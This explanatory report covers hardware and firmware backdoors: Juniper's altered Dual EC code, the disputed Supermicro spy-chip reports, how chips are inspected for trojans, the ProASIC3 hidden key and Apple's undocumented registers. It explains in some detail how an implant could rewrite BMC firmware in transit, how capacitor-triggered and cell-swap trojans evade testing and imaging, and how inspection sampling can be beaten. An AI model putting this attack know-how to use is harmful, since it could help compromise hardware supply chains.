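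Juniper's first repair restored the old Q and left the error in place, so anyone who knew the old d could have used it again. In January 2016 the researchers presented their findings on the 2008 changes at a cryptography conference. Days later Juniper announced it would replace the random number generator, according to Silicon UK's *Juniper To Remove Flawed Encryption Code*. The company promised to remove Dual EC and X9.31 in the first half of the year, and said it had found no other unauthorized code in ScreenOS or Junos, its main operating system (ITPro's *Juniper Networks to ditch alleged NSA eavesdropping code*).

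### Questions from Congress

Early suspicion fell on several governments, but it was all conjecture. The day after the announcement, an unnamed American official confirmed that the US government was investigating, according to Reuters' *‘Rogue Code’ Found in Juniper Networks Software* (2015). OODA Loop's *Researchers Solve Juniper Backdoor Mystery; Signs Point to NSA* quotes a news report that named the NSA, a partner such as Britain or Israel, Russia and China as possible culprits. Unnamed American officials did not believe their own intelligence services were responsible. Nicholas Weaver thought the NSA might have been there first and that others had displaced it later (Menn, *Juniper Networks will drop code tied to National Security Agency*, 2016).

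Juniper disclosed little. In 2016 it told the security researcher Andy Isaacson that it had installed Dual EC because of a "customer requirement", according to a message that Reuters saw and reported in October 2020. It did not name the customer.

On 10 June 2020 Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Juniper with two other senators and 13 members of the House. *Wyden, Lee, Booker and 13 House Members Question Juniper Networks*, published by Wyden's office, says that Juniper had promised a full investigation but had never publicly accounted for the incident. The members asked who had generated Q, why the nonces had grown to 32 bytes, and which employees had approved the changes. They added that when Juniper obtained American and Canadian government certification for ScreenOS in August 2009, its application had listed several other approved algorithms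 but not Dual EC. blog.cyberwar.nl (2020) reprints the letter.

Juniper's general counsel, Brian Martin, replied on 17 July. He attributed the intrusions to what the company believed was "a sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" that had gained the ability to read and change the source code of ScreenOS (Juniper Networks, 2020). He wrote that Juniper had hired an outside forensics firm, had reported the attack to the FBI, and did not put backdoors in its products. He did not explain Q or the longer nonces, and he cited competition as a reason for withholding proprietary details. According to Reuters, Juniper also told the members that it had never investigated why it installed Dual EC.

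Martin maintained that the intrusion was "neither caused nor aided" by Dual EC. Green told CyberScoop (*After SolarWinds breach, lawmakers ask NSA for help*) that this was technically true, because the hackers had not used Dual EC to break into Juniper. But he said it obscured the broader point that, once inside, they altered the algorithm to spy on Juniper's customers.

In January 2021, Wyden and other members of Congress questioned the NSA. Suspected Russian spies had just entered several federal agencies through software updates from another American supplier, SolarWinds, and the members wanted to know why the government had not learned more from Juniper's case. They asked whether the NSA had known that Dual EC contained a backdoor when it submitted the algorithm to NIST. They also asked whether it had asked Juniper to include Dual EC, points other than the published ones, or Extended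 Random, according to the Office of Rep. Stephen Lynch's *Lynch Joins Letter Questioning NSA Response Following Supply Chain Hacks*.

NSA officials told Wyden's staff in 2018 that the agency had written a "lessons learned" report, but the agency later said it could not find the report. Three former senior intelligence officials told Reuters that the NSA must now weigh the possible fallout before it seeks a backdoor, and arrange for some kind of warning in case adversaries discover and manipulate the backdoor. The agency declined to describe its rules.

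### Chinese hackers and a Pentagon request

In September 2021 Bloomberg published the fullest account so far of the intrusions and of Juniper's decision to use Dual EC. It attributed the intrusions to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. Its sources were two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal company document its reporters had read.

According to this account, the hackers stole a file containing the ScreenOS source code from an engineer's computer in 2012. Juniper discovered the theft but thought the hackers were after trade secrets. The hackers returned soon afterwards, reached the server where the company prepared new versions of ScreenOS, and changed Q. In 2014 they broke in again and added the password. Juniper noticed that intrusion too, but did not connect it with the earlier one. After the 2015 code review, it hired the forensics firm Mandiant,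 and the investigators concluded that APT 5 was responsible.

The date the password first appeared is a partial check on this account, but sources disagree about it. Checkoway and colleagues date the first version that contained it to April 2013, which would be too early for a break-in in 2014. CIRCL dates the same version to April 2014, which is consistent with a break-in that year.

Reuters had reported in 2020, citing two people familiar with the case, that investigators blamed the Chinese government. Another person told CyberScoop that the hackers' methods pointed to China. These accounts agree, but they may all derive from the same investigation. China's foreign ministry told Bloomberg that it opposed all cyberattacks and accused the United States of large-scale surveillance. Juniper has attributed the attack to a state but has not named it. The attribution to China is plausible but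 remains an allegation, because outsiders cannot examine the document or the forensic evidence.

Bloomberg also reported that the Defense Department was the customer for whom Juniper added Dual EC. A former senior American intelligence official and three Juniper employees said that by 2008 the department had made the algorithm a condition for certain future contracts with the military and intelligence agencies. Some Juniper engineers were worried because they knew of Shumow and Ferguson's 2007 warning. Juniper went ahead because NIST had approved the algorithm and the company wanted to please a large customer. The department declined to discuss its relationship with Juniper.

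This is also an allegation, but Juniper supported part of it by acknowledging that a customer had asked for Dual EC. Only the anonymous sources identify that customer. Bloomberg also wrongly states that Dual EC became a federal standard in 2008, although NIST published it in 2006.

A Pentagon request could have been innocent, and would fit former NSA official Richard George's claim that the agency wanted to use Dual EC in its own equipment. But it would not explain why Juniper used a different Q, since certification required the points in the standard, or why Juniper left Dual EC out of its certification application. If the Pentagon also supplied Q, it could have kept the matching d. Bloomberg's sources did not say where Q came from, and Juniper has not released the records that might show this.

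## The disputed Supermicro implant reports, 2018–2021

Bloomberg's account of the Juniper intrusions relied on unnamed sources, but it concerned a backdoor that outsiders had already found in the firmware. Its reports about Supermicro, a server maker in San Jose, California, have no comparable public evidence to support them. On 4 October 2018 its magazine Businessweek claimed that the Chinese military had secretly placed a spy chip on Supermicro's motherboards, the main circuit boards of its servers. In February 2021 Bloomberg widened the accusation in a longer report. Bloomberg has retracted neither report, but no named company has confirmed the story and nobody has shown an altered board in public, so the case is classed here as alleged.

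### The report of October 2018

According to Bloomberg, the Chinese military designed a small chip and got it onto the boards through secret design changes at the factory. *Apple Calls on Bloomberg to Retract Story* (Fleishman, 2018) summarizes the claim that the chip could subvert a server's operating system, contact computers that China controlled and pass on data such as encryption keys. *UK cyber security agency backs Apple, Amazon China hack denials* (Reuters, 2018) lists the alleged victims as around 30 companies and several US government agencies.

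The story described two discoveries. Amazon was considering buying Elemental, a video-compression company whose servers used Supermicro boards, and hired an outside firm to examine them. According to the passage quoted by SiliconANGLE (2018), the firm found a chip "not much bigger than a grain of rice" that was not in the original design. Apple supposedly found suspicious chips around May 2015, after noticing odd network activity and firmware problems, and told the FBI. MacRumors' *NSA Senior Advisor Latest to Question Report* (2018) notes that two senior Apple insiders were the source for the report to the FBI.

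Bloomberg said it had conducted more than 100 interviews in over a year and had 17 anonymous sources, including government officials and company insiders. It wrote that they confirmed "the manipulation of hardware and other elements of the attacks". That wording does not show how many of them confirmed the chip itself, or how many had seen one.

The hardware specialist Joe FitzPatrick, whom the story named, had only explained to the reporters how such an implant could work in principle. He later said on a podcast that the scenario "didn't make sense", and he was uneasy that the published details matched his hypothetical examples so closely. The technical details are therefore poor corroboration, because they may have come from him. The match does not prove that the reporters mistook his examples for facts, since a real implant might well follow the obvious design.

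### The denials

Apple (2018) replied on the day of publication that it had "never found malicious chips, 'hardware manipulations' or vulnerabilities purposely planted in any server". It also said that it had never been in contact with the FBI about such an incident and was under no gag order. Its best guess was that Bloomberg had confused the matter with an infected software driver that Apple had found on one Supermicro server in a laboratory in 2016 and judged accidental. Apple stopped buying from Supermicro that year, for reasons it called unrelated. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, later asked Bloomberg to retract the story, apparently the first time Apple had publicly asked any publication for a retraction.

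Amazon's denial is just as specific. In *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek’s Erroneous Article*, Steve Schmidt, security chief of Amazon's cloud computing division, AWS, wrote that Amazon had commissioned only one outside security report on Elemental, that the report identified no modified chips or hardware, and that Bloomberg admitted it had never seen it. He also denied Bloomberg's claim that Amazon had found altered boards in a Beijing data centre, and rejected the suggestion that Amazon had sold equipment there to get rid of Supermicro servers. He said Amazon sold the equipment because of new Chinese rules for foreign cloud companies.

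Supermicro told Reuters that it had never sold servers with malicious chips or found any in its hardware, and that no customer had ever reported finding one. It also said that no government agency had contacted it about the matter.

Bloomberg reported that Apple and Amazon had found the chips, so if their denials are true, the story's central claim is false, even if a chip went unnoticed. Apple inspects new servers and updates their firmware before using them, but that might not reveal a well-made hardware implant. Deliberately false denials would have exposed both listed companies to shareholder lawsuits.

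Officials from several governments commented within weeks. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Releases Statement on Bloomberg Report on Alleged Server Hacking Incident* reproduces the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) statement, and CyberScoop's *NSA official* reports remarks by Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official. The quotations from Kirstjen Nielsen and Dan Coats come from a later press release by Supermicro (2021).

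| Agency or official | Date | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ | 5 October 2018 | "no reason to doubt the detailed assessments made by AWS and Apple" |
| DHS | 6 October 2018 | "no reason to doubt the statements from the companies named in the story" |
| Rob Joyce, NSA | 10 October 2018 | "I don't have a lead to pull from the government side" |
| Kirstjen Nielsen, Secretary of Homeland Security | 2018 | "do not have any evidence that supports the article" |
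| Dan Coats, Director of National Intelligence | 2018 | "we've seen no evidence" |

The first two statements express confidence in the companies without mentioning any investigation by the agencies. ITPro Today's *U.S. Agency Backs Tech Firms Denying China Hacked Their Systems* reports that Bloomberg's sources answered the DHS statement by saying the matter belonged to an FBI counter-intelligence inquiry in which DHS might not be involved.

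Joyce's remarks are harder to explain away. He said he had "pretty great access" and had looked for evidence, that companies had searched their networks and found nothing, and that he was "befuddled". He asked anyone who knew of such tampering to contact the NSA, DHS or the FBI. An official protecting a secret inquiry might still have said this, but a public appeal for witnesses would have been an unusual way to protect it. The FBI's director, Christopher Wray, did not explicitly deny the reports when he warned officials to "be careful what you read".

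### The audit that Supermicro commissioned

Supermicro hired an investigations firm in October 2018 and wrote to its customers about the result on 11 December. *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards* (Menn, 2018) identified the firm as Nardello, citing a person familiar with the work. According to Supermicro (2018), the firm tested "a representative sample" of motherboards, including the type pictured in the Businessweek article, boards bought by companies the article mentioned, and newer ones. After examining the boards and running "a range of functional tests", the firm found "absolutely no evidence of malicious hardware", according to the letter as quoted in Bloomberg's *Super Micro Says Third-Party Test Found No Malicious Hardware*.

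The audit counts against the idea that Supermicro's boards contained spy chips as a matter of course. It is much weaker evidence against a small or targeted operation. If a fraction p of all boards carry an implant and the auditors pick n boards at random, the chance that they miss every altered one is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If one board in 1,000 is altered, for example, auditors who test 100 boards have a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, they would need to test about 3,000. If the factory altered only boards for certain customers, testing any number of boards from other deliveries would not help. A functional test could also miss an implant that stays inactive until it receives a signal. Supermicro chose and paid the firm, so customers had to trust its account of the work to some extent.

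### How a six-pin part could take over a server

A chip the size of a grain of rice could compromise a server by corrupting a more powerful component, without having to process all of the server's data itself. The obvious target is the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the motherboard that lets administrators restart the machine or reinstall its operating system over the network. The BMC runs its own software before the main processor has power.

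In *Making sense of the Supermicro motherboard attack*, published on Light Blue Touchpaper, the University of Cambridge hardware security researcher Theodore Markettos worked out how the attack might proceed. An animation in the Businessweek article showed a Supermicro B1DRi board with the alleged implant in an unused space between the BMC and what was probably the flash chip that stores its firmware. The implant appeared to be a six-pin part, about 1 by 2 millimetres, in the kind of ceramic package normally used for simple components such as capacitors.

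The BMC and its flash chip communicate over a serial connection with four signal wires. One wire selects the flash chip, one carries a clock signal, one carries the BMC's requests and one carries the replies. An implant would need a pin for each wire and two more for power, six in total.

The flash chip sends one bit per clock tick. If the BMC reads the firmware from the beginning without interruption, the millionth byte arrives after about eight million ticks. An implant in the reply wire can therefore count ticks to find the right place, change a few bits there, and pass the rest through. The BMC then receives altered firmware, although the contents of the flash chip are still genuine.

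The firmware for this board fills 32 mebibytes, far more than such a small implant could plausibly replace. But Markettos pointed out that the program that starts the BMC has an option to load its operating system over the network instead of from the flash chip. If that option was enabled, which he called "a substantial if", the implant would only have to change a few settings to make the BMC load a malicious operating system from the attacker's computer.

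A corrupted BMC could read and write much of the server's main memory, because it shares a fast internal connection with the graphics and network hardware. It could then send data out over the network. Markettos found no sign that the BMC chip checked a digital signature on its firmware, so the chip would probably have accepted an altered version.

One reader of Markettos's article asked why the attackers would make a special chip when they could simply install malicious firmware at the factory. Markettos answered that customers often replace the firmware, whereas an implant would keep working after an update as long as the new version was not too different from the old one.

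A hardware engineer objected that if the implant shared the reply wire with the flash chip, the two would send conflicting signals. Markettos thought a stronger signal from the implant could override the chip's. Another engineer proposed inserting the implant into the wire instead, so that every signal had to pass through it. This would require changing the board's layout files and the instructions for the machines that place the components. A factory could do both, but more people would have a chance to notice.

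An administrator of large computer clusters pointed out that a well-run data centre keeps its BMCs on a separate network with no route to the internet, so the implant could not fetch anything from outside there. Markettos agreed that this part of the scenario did not fit perfectly. He suggested that the BMC might send data through the server's main network connection instead, but that would take more elaborate code than changing a few settings.

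Markettos concluded that the story "seems to pass the sniff test", but he had reconstructed the attack from illustrations that might have been an artist's idea. One of the engineers thought the pictured part resembled an ordinary radio component, which would have looked out of place in that area of the board.

Two researchers later built working implants. In December 2018 Trammell Hudson showed at a hackers' conference in Leipzig that he could alter a Supermicro BMC's firmware as it travelled from the flash chip. He replaced a tiny resistor on the connection with a programmable chip, attached with clearly visible wires. In October 2019 Monta Elkins demonstrated a cheaper attack, soldering a chip from a $2 hobbyist board into a Cisco firewall. The chip imitated an administrator at the maintenance port and created a new account for the attacker. Elkins's tools cost about $200.

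Hudson's experiment answers the objection that the attack was technically impossible, and Elkins's shows that a single implant need not be expensive. But both men altered equipment they physically had. They did not test whether a state could add a disguised chip during mass production without the factory, the manufacturer or the customers noticing, and they provided no evidence that anyone had done so.

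### The report of February 2021

Bloomberg published another report on the subject on 12 February 2021, citing 14 former law-enforcement and intelligence officials who said federal agencies had spent much of the past decade examining Chinese exploitation of Supermicro's products. Five of them said the FBI had begun monitoring a small group of Supermicro workers around 2012, using warrants under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Schneier's *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems* quotes these passages. Bloomberg did not accuse Supermicro itself of wrongdoing in the report.

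Bloomberg's 2021 article described three incidents. In 2010 the Defense Department allegedly found thousands of its servers sending data about its networks to China because someone had tampered with their firmware. In 2014 Intel allegedly suffered an intrusion after a server downloaded malicious software from Supermicro's update site. Only the third incident involved added chips. Several people in the technology industry said that the FBI or the Air Force had warned them about such chips on Supermicro boards.

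Only the third incident resembles the 2018 claim, but summaries of the report have obscured this difference. The trade publication DCD, for instance, attributes the 2010 incident to "secret chips". A commenter on Schneier's blog, posting as Alan, suggested that the whole story might have begun with a similar mistake, as people who heard that a chip contained malicious firmware described it first as a malicious chip and then as a chip that someone had added. This is conjecture, but it would explain how several sincere sources could describe a chip that none of them had seen.

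The most detailed account from a named source came from Mike Quinn, a former executive at Cisco and Microsoft. He said that Air Force officials had briefed him because they did not want a potential contractor to use Supermicro equipment. They told him that the chip "was blended into the trace on a multilayered board" (traces are the copper lines that serve as a board's wiring). Quinn's account was secondhand, and Bloomberg did not reveal when the briefing took place or which company he worked for.

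Clive Robinson, a regular commenter on Schneier's blog, argued that Quinn's description made little technical sense because a chip needs several connections, and placing one inside a board would disturb the fast signals in the traces and require a specially made board. The signal problem is weaker for the line between the BMC and its flash chip, which is fairly slow, but the board would still have to be specially made.

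*Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions* (Hackett, 2021) notes that Bloomberg did not try to add to its claims about Apple and Amazon, and that it mentioned the two companies only to say they had demanded a retraction. The article quotes Matt Tait, a security researcher at the University of Texas, who objected that the accusation was too big to rest on "third- and fourth-hand sourcing". Tait thought Bloomberg should have published documents or not run the story.

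Schneier had not believed the 2018 report, but he now wrote that he seemed to have been wrong. He explained under his post that he knew independently that the Defense Department took the threat seriously and was funding research into defences. This is evidence that the department was concerned about the threat, but it does not show that anyone had altered a Supermicro board. Nicholas Weaver, commenting on the same post, found such an attack plausible but would not believe this account until other news organizations confirmed it.

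Supermicro called the report "a mishmash of disparate and inaccurate allegations". It acknowledged that an Intel employee had once raised a question that it could not verify, and said it had since replaced the update site with a more secure one. It also said that neither the government nor any customer had ever contacted it about the alleged investigations. According to the company, the NSA had told Bloomberg in January that it stood by its 2018 comments and "cannot confirm that this incident—or the subsequent response actions described—ever occurred". China described the accusations as attempts to discredit it and its companies, according to Prucková's *SuperMicro supply chain breach (since 2010)*.

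The FBI could have been investigating despite these denials. It would probably not have told Supermicro that it was watching some of the company's staff, and "cannot confirm" is weaker than "did not happen". But even if the FBI obtained its warrants, they would show only that a court found enough reason to suspect certain people of working for a foreign power. The FBI could have obtained them without producing an altered board.

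Supermicro also pointed out that several agencies that had supposedly investigated it were still using its products. Bloomberg had reported that officials kept the servers off classified networks but left many in place elsewhere to avoid alerting China. The agencies' continued use of the products is therefore weak evidence for or against the story. Supermicro moved manufacturing out of China after the first report, but it attributed the move to customers' worries and continued to deny the story.

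In 2026, American prosecutors brought charges over the smuggling of AI chips to China. Those charges are not evidence that anyone tampered with the boards Supermicro sold to its customers.

### What would settle the dispute

Krebs (2018), a computer-crime journalist, wrote the day after the first report that nobody had yet corroborated it. The lack of an altered board has become stronger evidence against the story over time. Apple alone had about 2,000 Supermicro servers in the business that the story described, and the cluster administrator who replied to Markettos estimated that servers usually leave a large data centre within three to five years. If many of the boards in use in 2015 had carried an extra chip, some would probably have reached the second-hand market by 2020, where researchers could have bought them. If China altered only a handful, the lack of a specimen is less surprising,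 but an attack on around 30 companies would be harder to believe.

Bloomberg's case rests on how many sources it had and on its standing by them for years despite the denials. One invented source could not account for so many interviews, and the evidence of a secret investigation is mainly what people remember of it. But the number of sources strengthens the case only if they learned of the chip independently. If most of their accounts came from a few government briefings, an error in those briefings could have affected all of those accounts. By contrast, NSA staff themselves documented the agency's interception of equipment in transit.

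The clearest proof would be an altered board with a record of everyone who had held it since it left the factory. Several laboratories could compare it with an unaltered board of the same version and with Supermicro's design files, trace the extra part's connections, and open the part to see whether it changed the BMC's firmware. This could show that the implant existed and worked. Showing that someone had added it during manufacture, and on whose orders, would require the record of who had held the board and probably factory documents or testimony.

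Documents could settle much of the question without an altered board to examine. Amazon could publish the outside report on Elemental's servers, which would show whether its examiners had found a chip. The FBI's files, if the inquiry took place, should show whether its agents had an altered board or were also relying on someone else's description.

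## What inspecting a finished chip can show, 2012–2026

An extra component on a Supermicro board would be a separate part that a laboratory could remove and open. A malicious change inside a chip is made of the same kinds of transistors and wires as the circuit around it, so inspectors can spot it only if they know what the chip should contain. The best reference is the layout file, the detailed drawing the factory uses to make the chip. Inspectors who lack the layout need a "golden chip", a copy they have good reason to think is unaltered.

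### The main methods

| Method | What inspectors compare the chip with | Does the chip survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Functional testing | The outputs its specification requires | Yes |
| Power and timing measurement | A golden chip or a model of normal behaviour | Yes |
| Infrared imaging through the silicon | The layout or images of a golden chip | Yes |
| Removing layers under an electron microscope | The layout or images of a golden chip | No |

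In functional testing, engineers feed the chip inputs and check its answers. They can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so a trojan that waits for an unusual one will probably escape. Suppose it responds to a single 64-bit number. At a billion numbers a second, trying them all would take

2⁶⁴ ÷ 10⁹ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 585 years.

Power and timing measurements can reveal an untriggered trojan, because its extra circuitry draws some current and slows nearby signals. But normal variation between chips hides the effect of a small trojan. According to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015), the method typically fails once the trojan is more than three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the original design. Even at the four-order limit, a trojan of just under a million transistors would go undetected on a chip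 with 10 billion.

Silicon is transparent to some infrared light, so an infrared camera can photograph the circuit through the back of the chip. The light's wavelength, about 1,000 nanometres, is too long to show the details that distinguish one logic gate from another. X-rays can show much finer structures without damaging the chip, but Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues point out in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) that high-resolution X-ray imaging has so far needed a synchrotron, a kind of particle accelerator.

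An electron microscope in an ordinary laboratory gives the necessary detail. Technicians polish or etch the chip away and photograph each layer as they expose it. The work destroys the chip, requires expensive equipment and takes many hours, so a buyer can examine only a small sample of chips.

### A trojan as small as one gate

*A2*, by Yang, Hicks and colleagues, describes a dilemma that trojan designers used to face. An elaborate trigger hides a trojan from functional tests but needs extra logic, which imaging or power measurements can reveal. A trojan without a trigger can be very small, but it is always on, so functional tests catch it.

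In 2016 the team, at the University of Michigan, built a trojan that avoids both problems. Its trigger is a capacitor, a component that stores charge, placed in an empty spot of the finished layout. The capacitor takes a little charge from a nearby wire each time the wire switches between 0 and 1. When it is full, it forces a storage cell to a chosen value. The team picked the cell that records whether the running program has the operating system's privileges. An attacker can therefore take over the machine by running a program whose harmless-looking instructions switch the wire repeatedly.

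According to the abstract of *A2*, the trojan can be as small as one gate. The team had it manufactured in a complete 65-nanometre open-source processor, and a varied set of test programs did not trigger it. This is stronger evidence than Becker's doping trojan, whose effect on Intel's generator was only theoretical, but it is still a laboratory result.

A designer could add a circuit that monitors sensitive signals for abnormal switching and raises an alarm. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* notes that the factory also makes any such circuit and could alter it so that it never reports the trojan. Comparing the finished chip with its layout does not rely on the chip's own circuits, and could show an added capacitor even if it never charged.

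### Four chips against their layouts

The largest public test of that comparison came in 2023 from Endres Puschner and colleagues in Bochum and Louvain, working with Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office. They had four chips, with feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, and the layout of each. Because a finished chip is difficult to alter, Thorben Moos, who had designed the chips for his doctorate, changed the layouts instead so that the genuine chips no longer matched them, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. The others then searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were.

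The searchers took several thousand electron microscope images of the lowest layers, which contain the standard cells, ready-made blocks that each perform a simple logical operation. Software compared more than 1.5 million cells with the layouts. It found 37 of the 40 changes and raised about 500 false alarms. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells.

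The overall success rate of 92.5 per cent overstates how well the method worked on the most modern chip. Moos had swapped one standard cell for another in 24 of the 40 cases, six on each chip. Dorschel and colleagues, who reanalysed the images, show that all three misses were such swaps, so the method found only three of the six on the most modern chip. That chip also produced 343 of the false alarms.

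The Bochum team hoped that a clean room and better microscopes would solve the problem. Dorschel and colleagues tested whether poor images were really to blame. They averaged up to 50 copies of each type of cell to remove dust and noise, then marked the positions of its vias, the vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots. For every two types of cell that had the same width but did different things, they calculated

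similarity = matching vias ÷ all vias in both cells.

If 12 of 16 vias match, the score is 0.75. The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 on the three older chips and 0.5 on the 28-nanometre one. Five pairs on the 28-nanometre chip scored a perfect 1, as did one pair each on the 90- and 40-nanometre chips. Sharper pictures of the same kind would not help tell these pairs apart, because their vias are in the same places.

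Most of the look-alikes are logical opposites. An XOR cell outputs 1 if its two inputs differ, and an XNOR cell outputs 1 if they are the same. Swapping one for the other lets an attacker reverse a decision without moving any wires. As a demonstration, the researchers altered the layout of Ibex, an open-source processor, so that its privilege check always passed. This took three swaps in a 65-nanometre version and two in a 28-nanometre version. They did not manufacture either version. A trojan this crude would be noticed as soon as a program used privileges it should not have. A version with a hidden trigger would need many more swaps.

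The improved software found all 24 of Moos's swaps, though he had not chosen any of them to be as hard to see as possible. On the 65-nanometre chip it also raised more than 5,000 false alarms because it misidentified bright specks as vias. A designer can prevent the swaps that are hardest to see by not using look-alike cells. Excluding nine types of cell from the 28-nanometre Ibex increased its area by only 0.013 per cent and its signal delays by only 0.047 per cent. An attacker at the factory could still insert the excluded cells, but they would no longer resemble the ones they replaced.

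Both studies assume that the inspectors have the chip's layout and that it contains no backdoor. A foreign buyer usually cannot count on either. The images also do not show changes in doping. Some microscopy can reveal them, but Dorschel and colleagues expect it to be expensive and difficult across an entire chip.

### From test chips to AI chips

Leading AI chips contain tens of billions of transistors and come from manufacturing processes several generations beyond 28 nanometres. Dorschel and colleagues predict that look-alike cells will become more common as circuits shrink, though they have only one 28-nanometre library to support this. The number of false alarms would be a problem even if the cells were no harder to tell apart. At the rate of the 2023 study, a chip with a billion cells would produce

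10⁹ × 500 ÷ 1,500,000 ≈ 333,000 false alarms.

If an analyst needed one minute for each, checking them would take about 5,500 hours, or nearly three working years, for a single chip.

Recent work on AI hardware describes the threat more than ways of detecting it. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) lists what a trojan in an AI processor could do, such as corrupt a model, plant a backdoor in it or leak information. These possibilities come from research rather than from trojans found in products. Inspectors also could not save effort by examining only a small security component. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that leading AI chips such as Nvidia's lack a dedicated hardware security module and that Nvidia's have a broader-purpose system processor instead. That processor's behavior depends partly on its firmware, which a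 picture of the circuit does not show.

Faster methods give less detail. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) describes a project, funded by the US Defense Department, to screen microcontrollers and other chips on delivery by measuring their power consumption and using a generative model to flag unusual behaviour. This could help a buyer identify counterfeits or chips with large alterations, but a trojan like A2 adds so little circuitry that its power consumption would be very hard to notice.

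### How many chips to inspect

Since the most detailed method destroys the chip, the buyer has to judge a whole delivery from a random sample. As with the Supermicro audit, the chance of missing every altered chip is (1 − p)ⁿ, so with 300 chips the chance of finding at least one depends heavily on the fraction p that the attacker has altered:

- 1 in 100 altered: 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent
- 1 in 10,000 altered: 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰ ≈ 3 per cent

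To have a 95 per cent chance in the second case, the inspectors would have to destroy about 30,000 chips. If each cost $30,000, the bill for the chips alone would rise from $9 million to $900 million.

The formula also assumes that inspectors recognize every altered chip they examine. Suppose they recognize only half, the rate for cell swaps on the 28-nanometre chip. With 1 chip in 100 altered, the chance of success falls to

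1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.5)³⁰⁰ ≈ 78 per cent.

Inspecting more copies of a chip helps only if misses are random, such as those caused by dust. If the attacker has used a cell that looks identical to the genuine one, inspectors will miss it on every copy, so a larger sample does not help.

The same is true of a backdoor that the designers put in themselves. Any single chip will contain it, but so will the layout, so comparing the two finds no difference. Inspectors have to recognize that a function should not be there, or at least that the maker never told customers about it. Researchers have found undisclosed functions in two well-known commercial products, and neither discovery came from photographing the silicon.

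### The ProASIC3's hidden key

The ProASIC3 is a chip that buyers program with their own circuit designs. Actel, an American company that later became part of Microsemi, sold it for military equipment and other uses. Skorobogatov and Woods (2012) reported in *Breakthrough Silicon Scanning Discovers Backdoor in Military Chip* that the chip contained a backdoor.

The conference slides for *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* (2012) outline a search made through JTAG, a standard connection that engineers use to test and program chips. The researchers went through the possible commands, measured the size of the storage register behind each and tested whether they could change its contents. They also studied files from the maker's design software for hints of unused areas. Some hidden functions required a key. The researchers estimated that standard power analysis,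 which deduces a key from tiny changes in a chip's power consumption, would take hundreds of years to defeat that kind of protection.

The researchers extracted the hidden key with a more sensitive technique developed by their sponsor, Quo Vadis Labs. The technique had taken 0.01 seconds to extract another of the chip's keys, compared with over an hour for standard equipment. Skorobogatov wrote in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that someone with the hidden key could switch off the chip's security, read the customer's design, change the encryption keys or permanently damage the chip. Customers could not remove the function with an update because it was part of the silicon.

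Microsemi replied that there was "no designed feature that would enable the circumvention of the user security". In a statement quoted in eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries*, the company said that the chip had an internal test facility, that this was disabled in all shipped devices, and that only the customer's own passcode could open it once the customer had programmed the chip. Microsemi also said it could not verify the claims because the researchers had not contacted it, according to New Electronics' *Microsemi reacts to ProASIC3 FPGA backdoor claim*.

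Skorobogatov later wrote that he had reviewed the findings with Microsemi and that the company confirmed he had found the factory test interface. If so, both sides agree that the function was designed into the chip. They disagree about whether it bypassed the customer's lock. The researchers say they extracted a separate key that worked even on a chip locked with the customer's own key, and Microsemi's answer does not account for it. The access is therefore best classed as demonstrated. An intention to betray customers is unproven, since chipmakers ordinarily need test functions.

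Nothing in the case suggests that a state was involved. News of an early draft spread online in May 2012 as a story about Chinese factories planting backdoors in American chips, and Skorobogatov denied ever claiming this. But in a letter asking governments for more funding, he had stressed that the chip was made in China. He and his sponsor also had an interest in promoting a scanning technology. This is a reason for caution about calling the test interface a backdoor, but not about the measurements.

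### Apple's undocumented registers

In the second case, attackers found the hidden function first. In early 2023, the Moscow security company Kaspersky noticed odd traffic from iPhones on its Wi-Fi network. It found spyware that arrived in an invisible iMessage attachment and exploited four previously unknown vulnerabilities. Kaspersky called the campaign Operation Triangulation.

Recent iPhones use hardware to protect the most sensitive part of the operating system's memory, even from an intruder who can write to the rest. Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023) found that the attackers had bypassed this protection using unknown hardware registers, small storage locations through which software controls a component. The attackers wrote the data, its destination and a short check value to the registers, and the hardware copied the data into the protected memory.

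Apple's firmware contains a list of the addresses that each component uses, but these registers were not on it. Larin searched the firmware and Apple's published source code and found no mention of them. He then noticed that most of the addresses lay between two ranges belonging to the graphics coprocessor. The attack code also began by writing to the graphics unit's power control, and when he tried to access the registers himself, the graphics coprocessor crashed, confirming that they belonged to it. The same function existed in the M1 chip used in Macs, but he recorded all access to the relevant addresses and found that macOS never used them.

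Larin and colleagues guessed that Apple's engineers or the factory had used the function for debugging or testing, or that it was there by mistake. In January 2024 the hardware specialist Hector Martin recognized the check value as an error-correcting code, which suggested that the function gave direct access to the processor's cache. This makes it more likely that the function was a debugging tool, but does not explain how the attackers learned to use it. They could have worked out the code by trial and error, but they also needed to know which registers to use and in what order. An earlier software release might have revealed this by accident, or somebody might have told them.

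Apple blocked the addresses through a software update in July 2023, a remedy that was not available for the ProASIC3. Apple also obscured the labels that might have shown what the registers were for.

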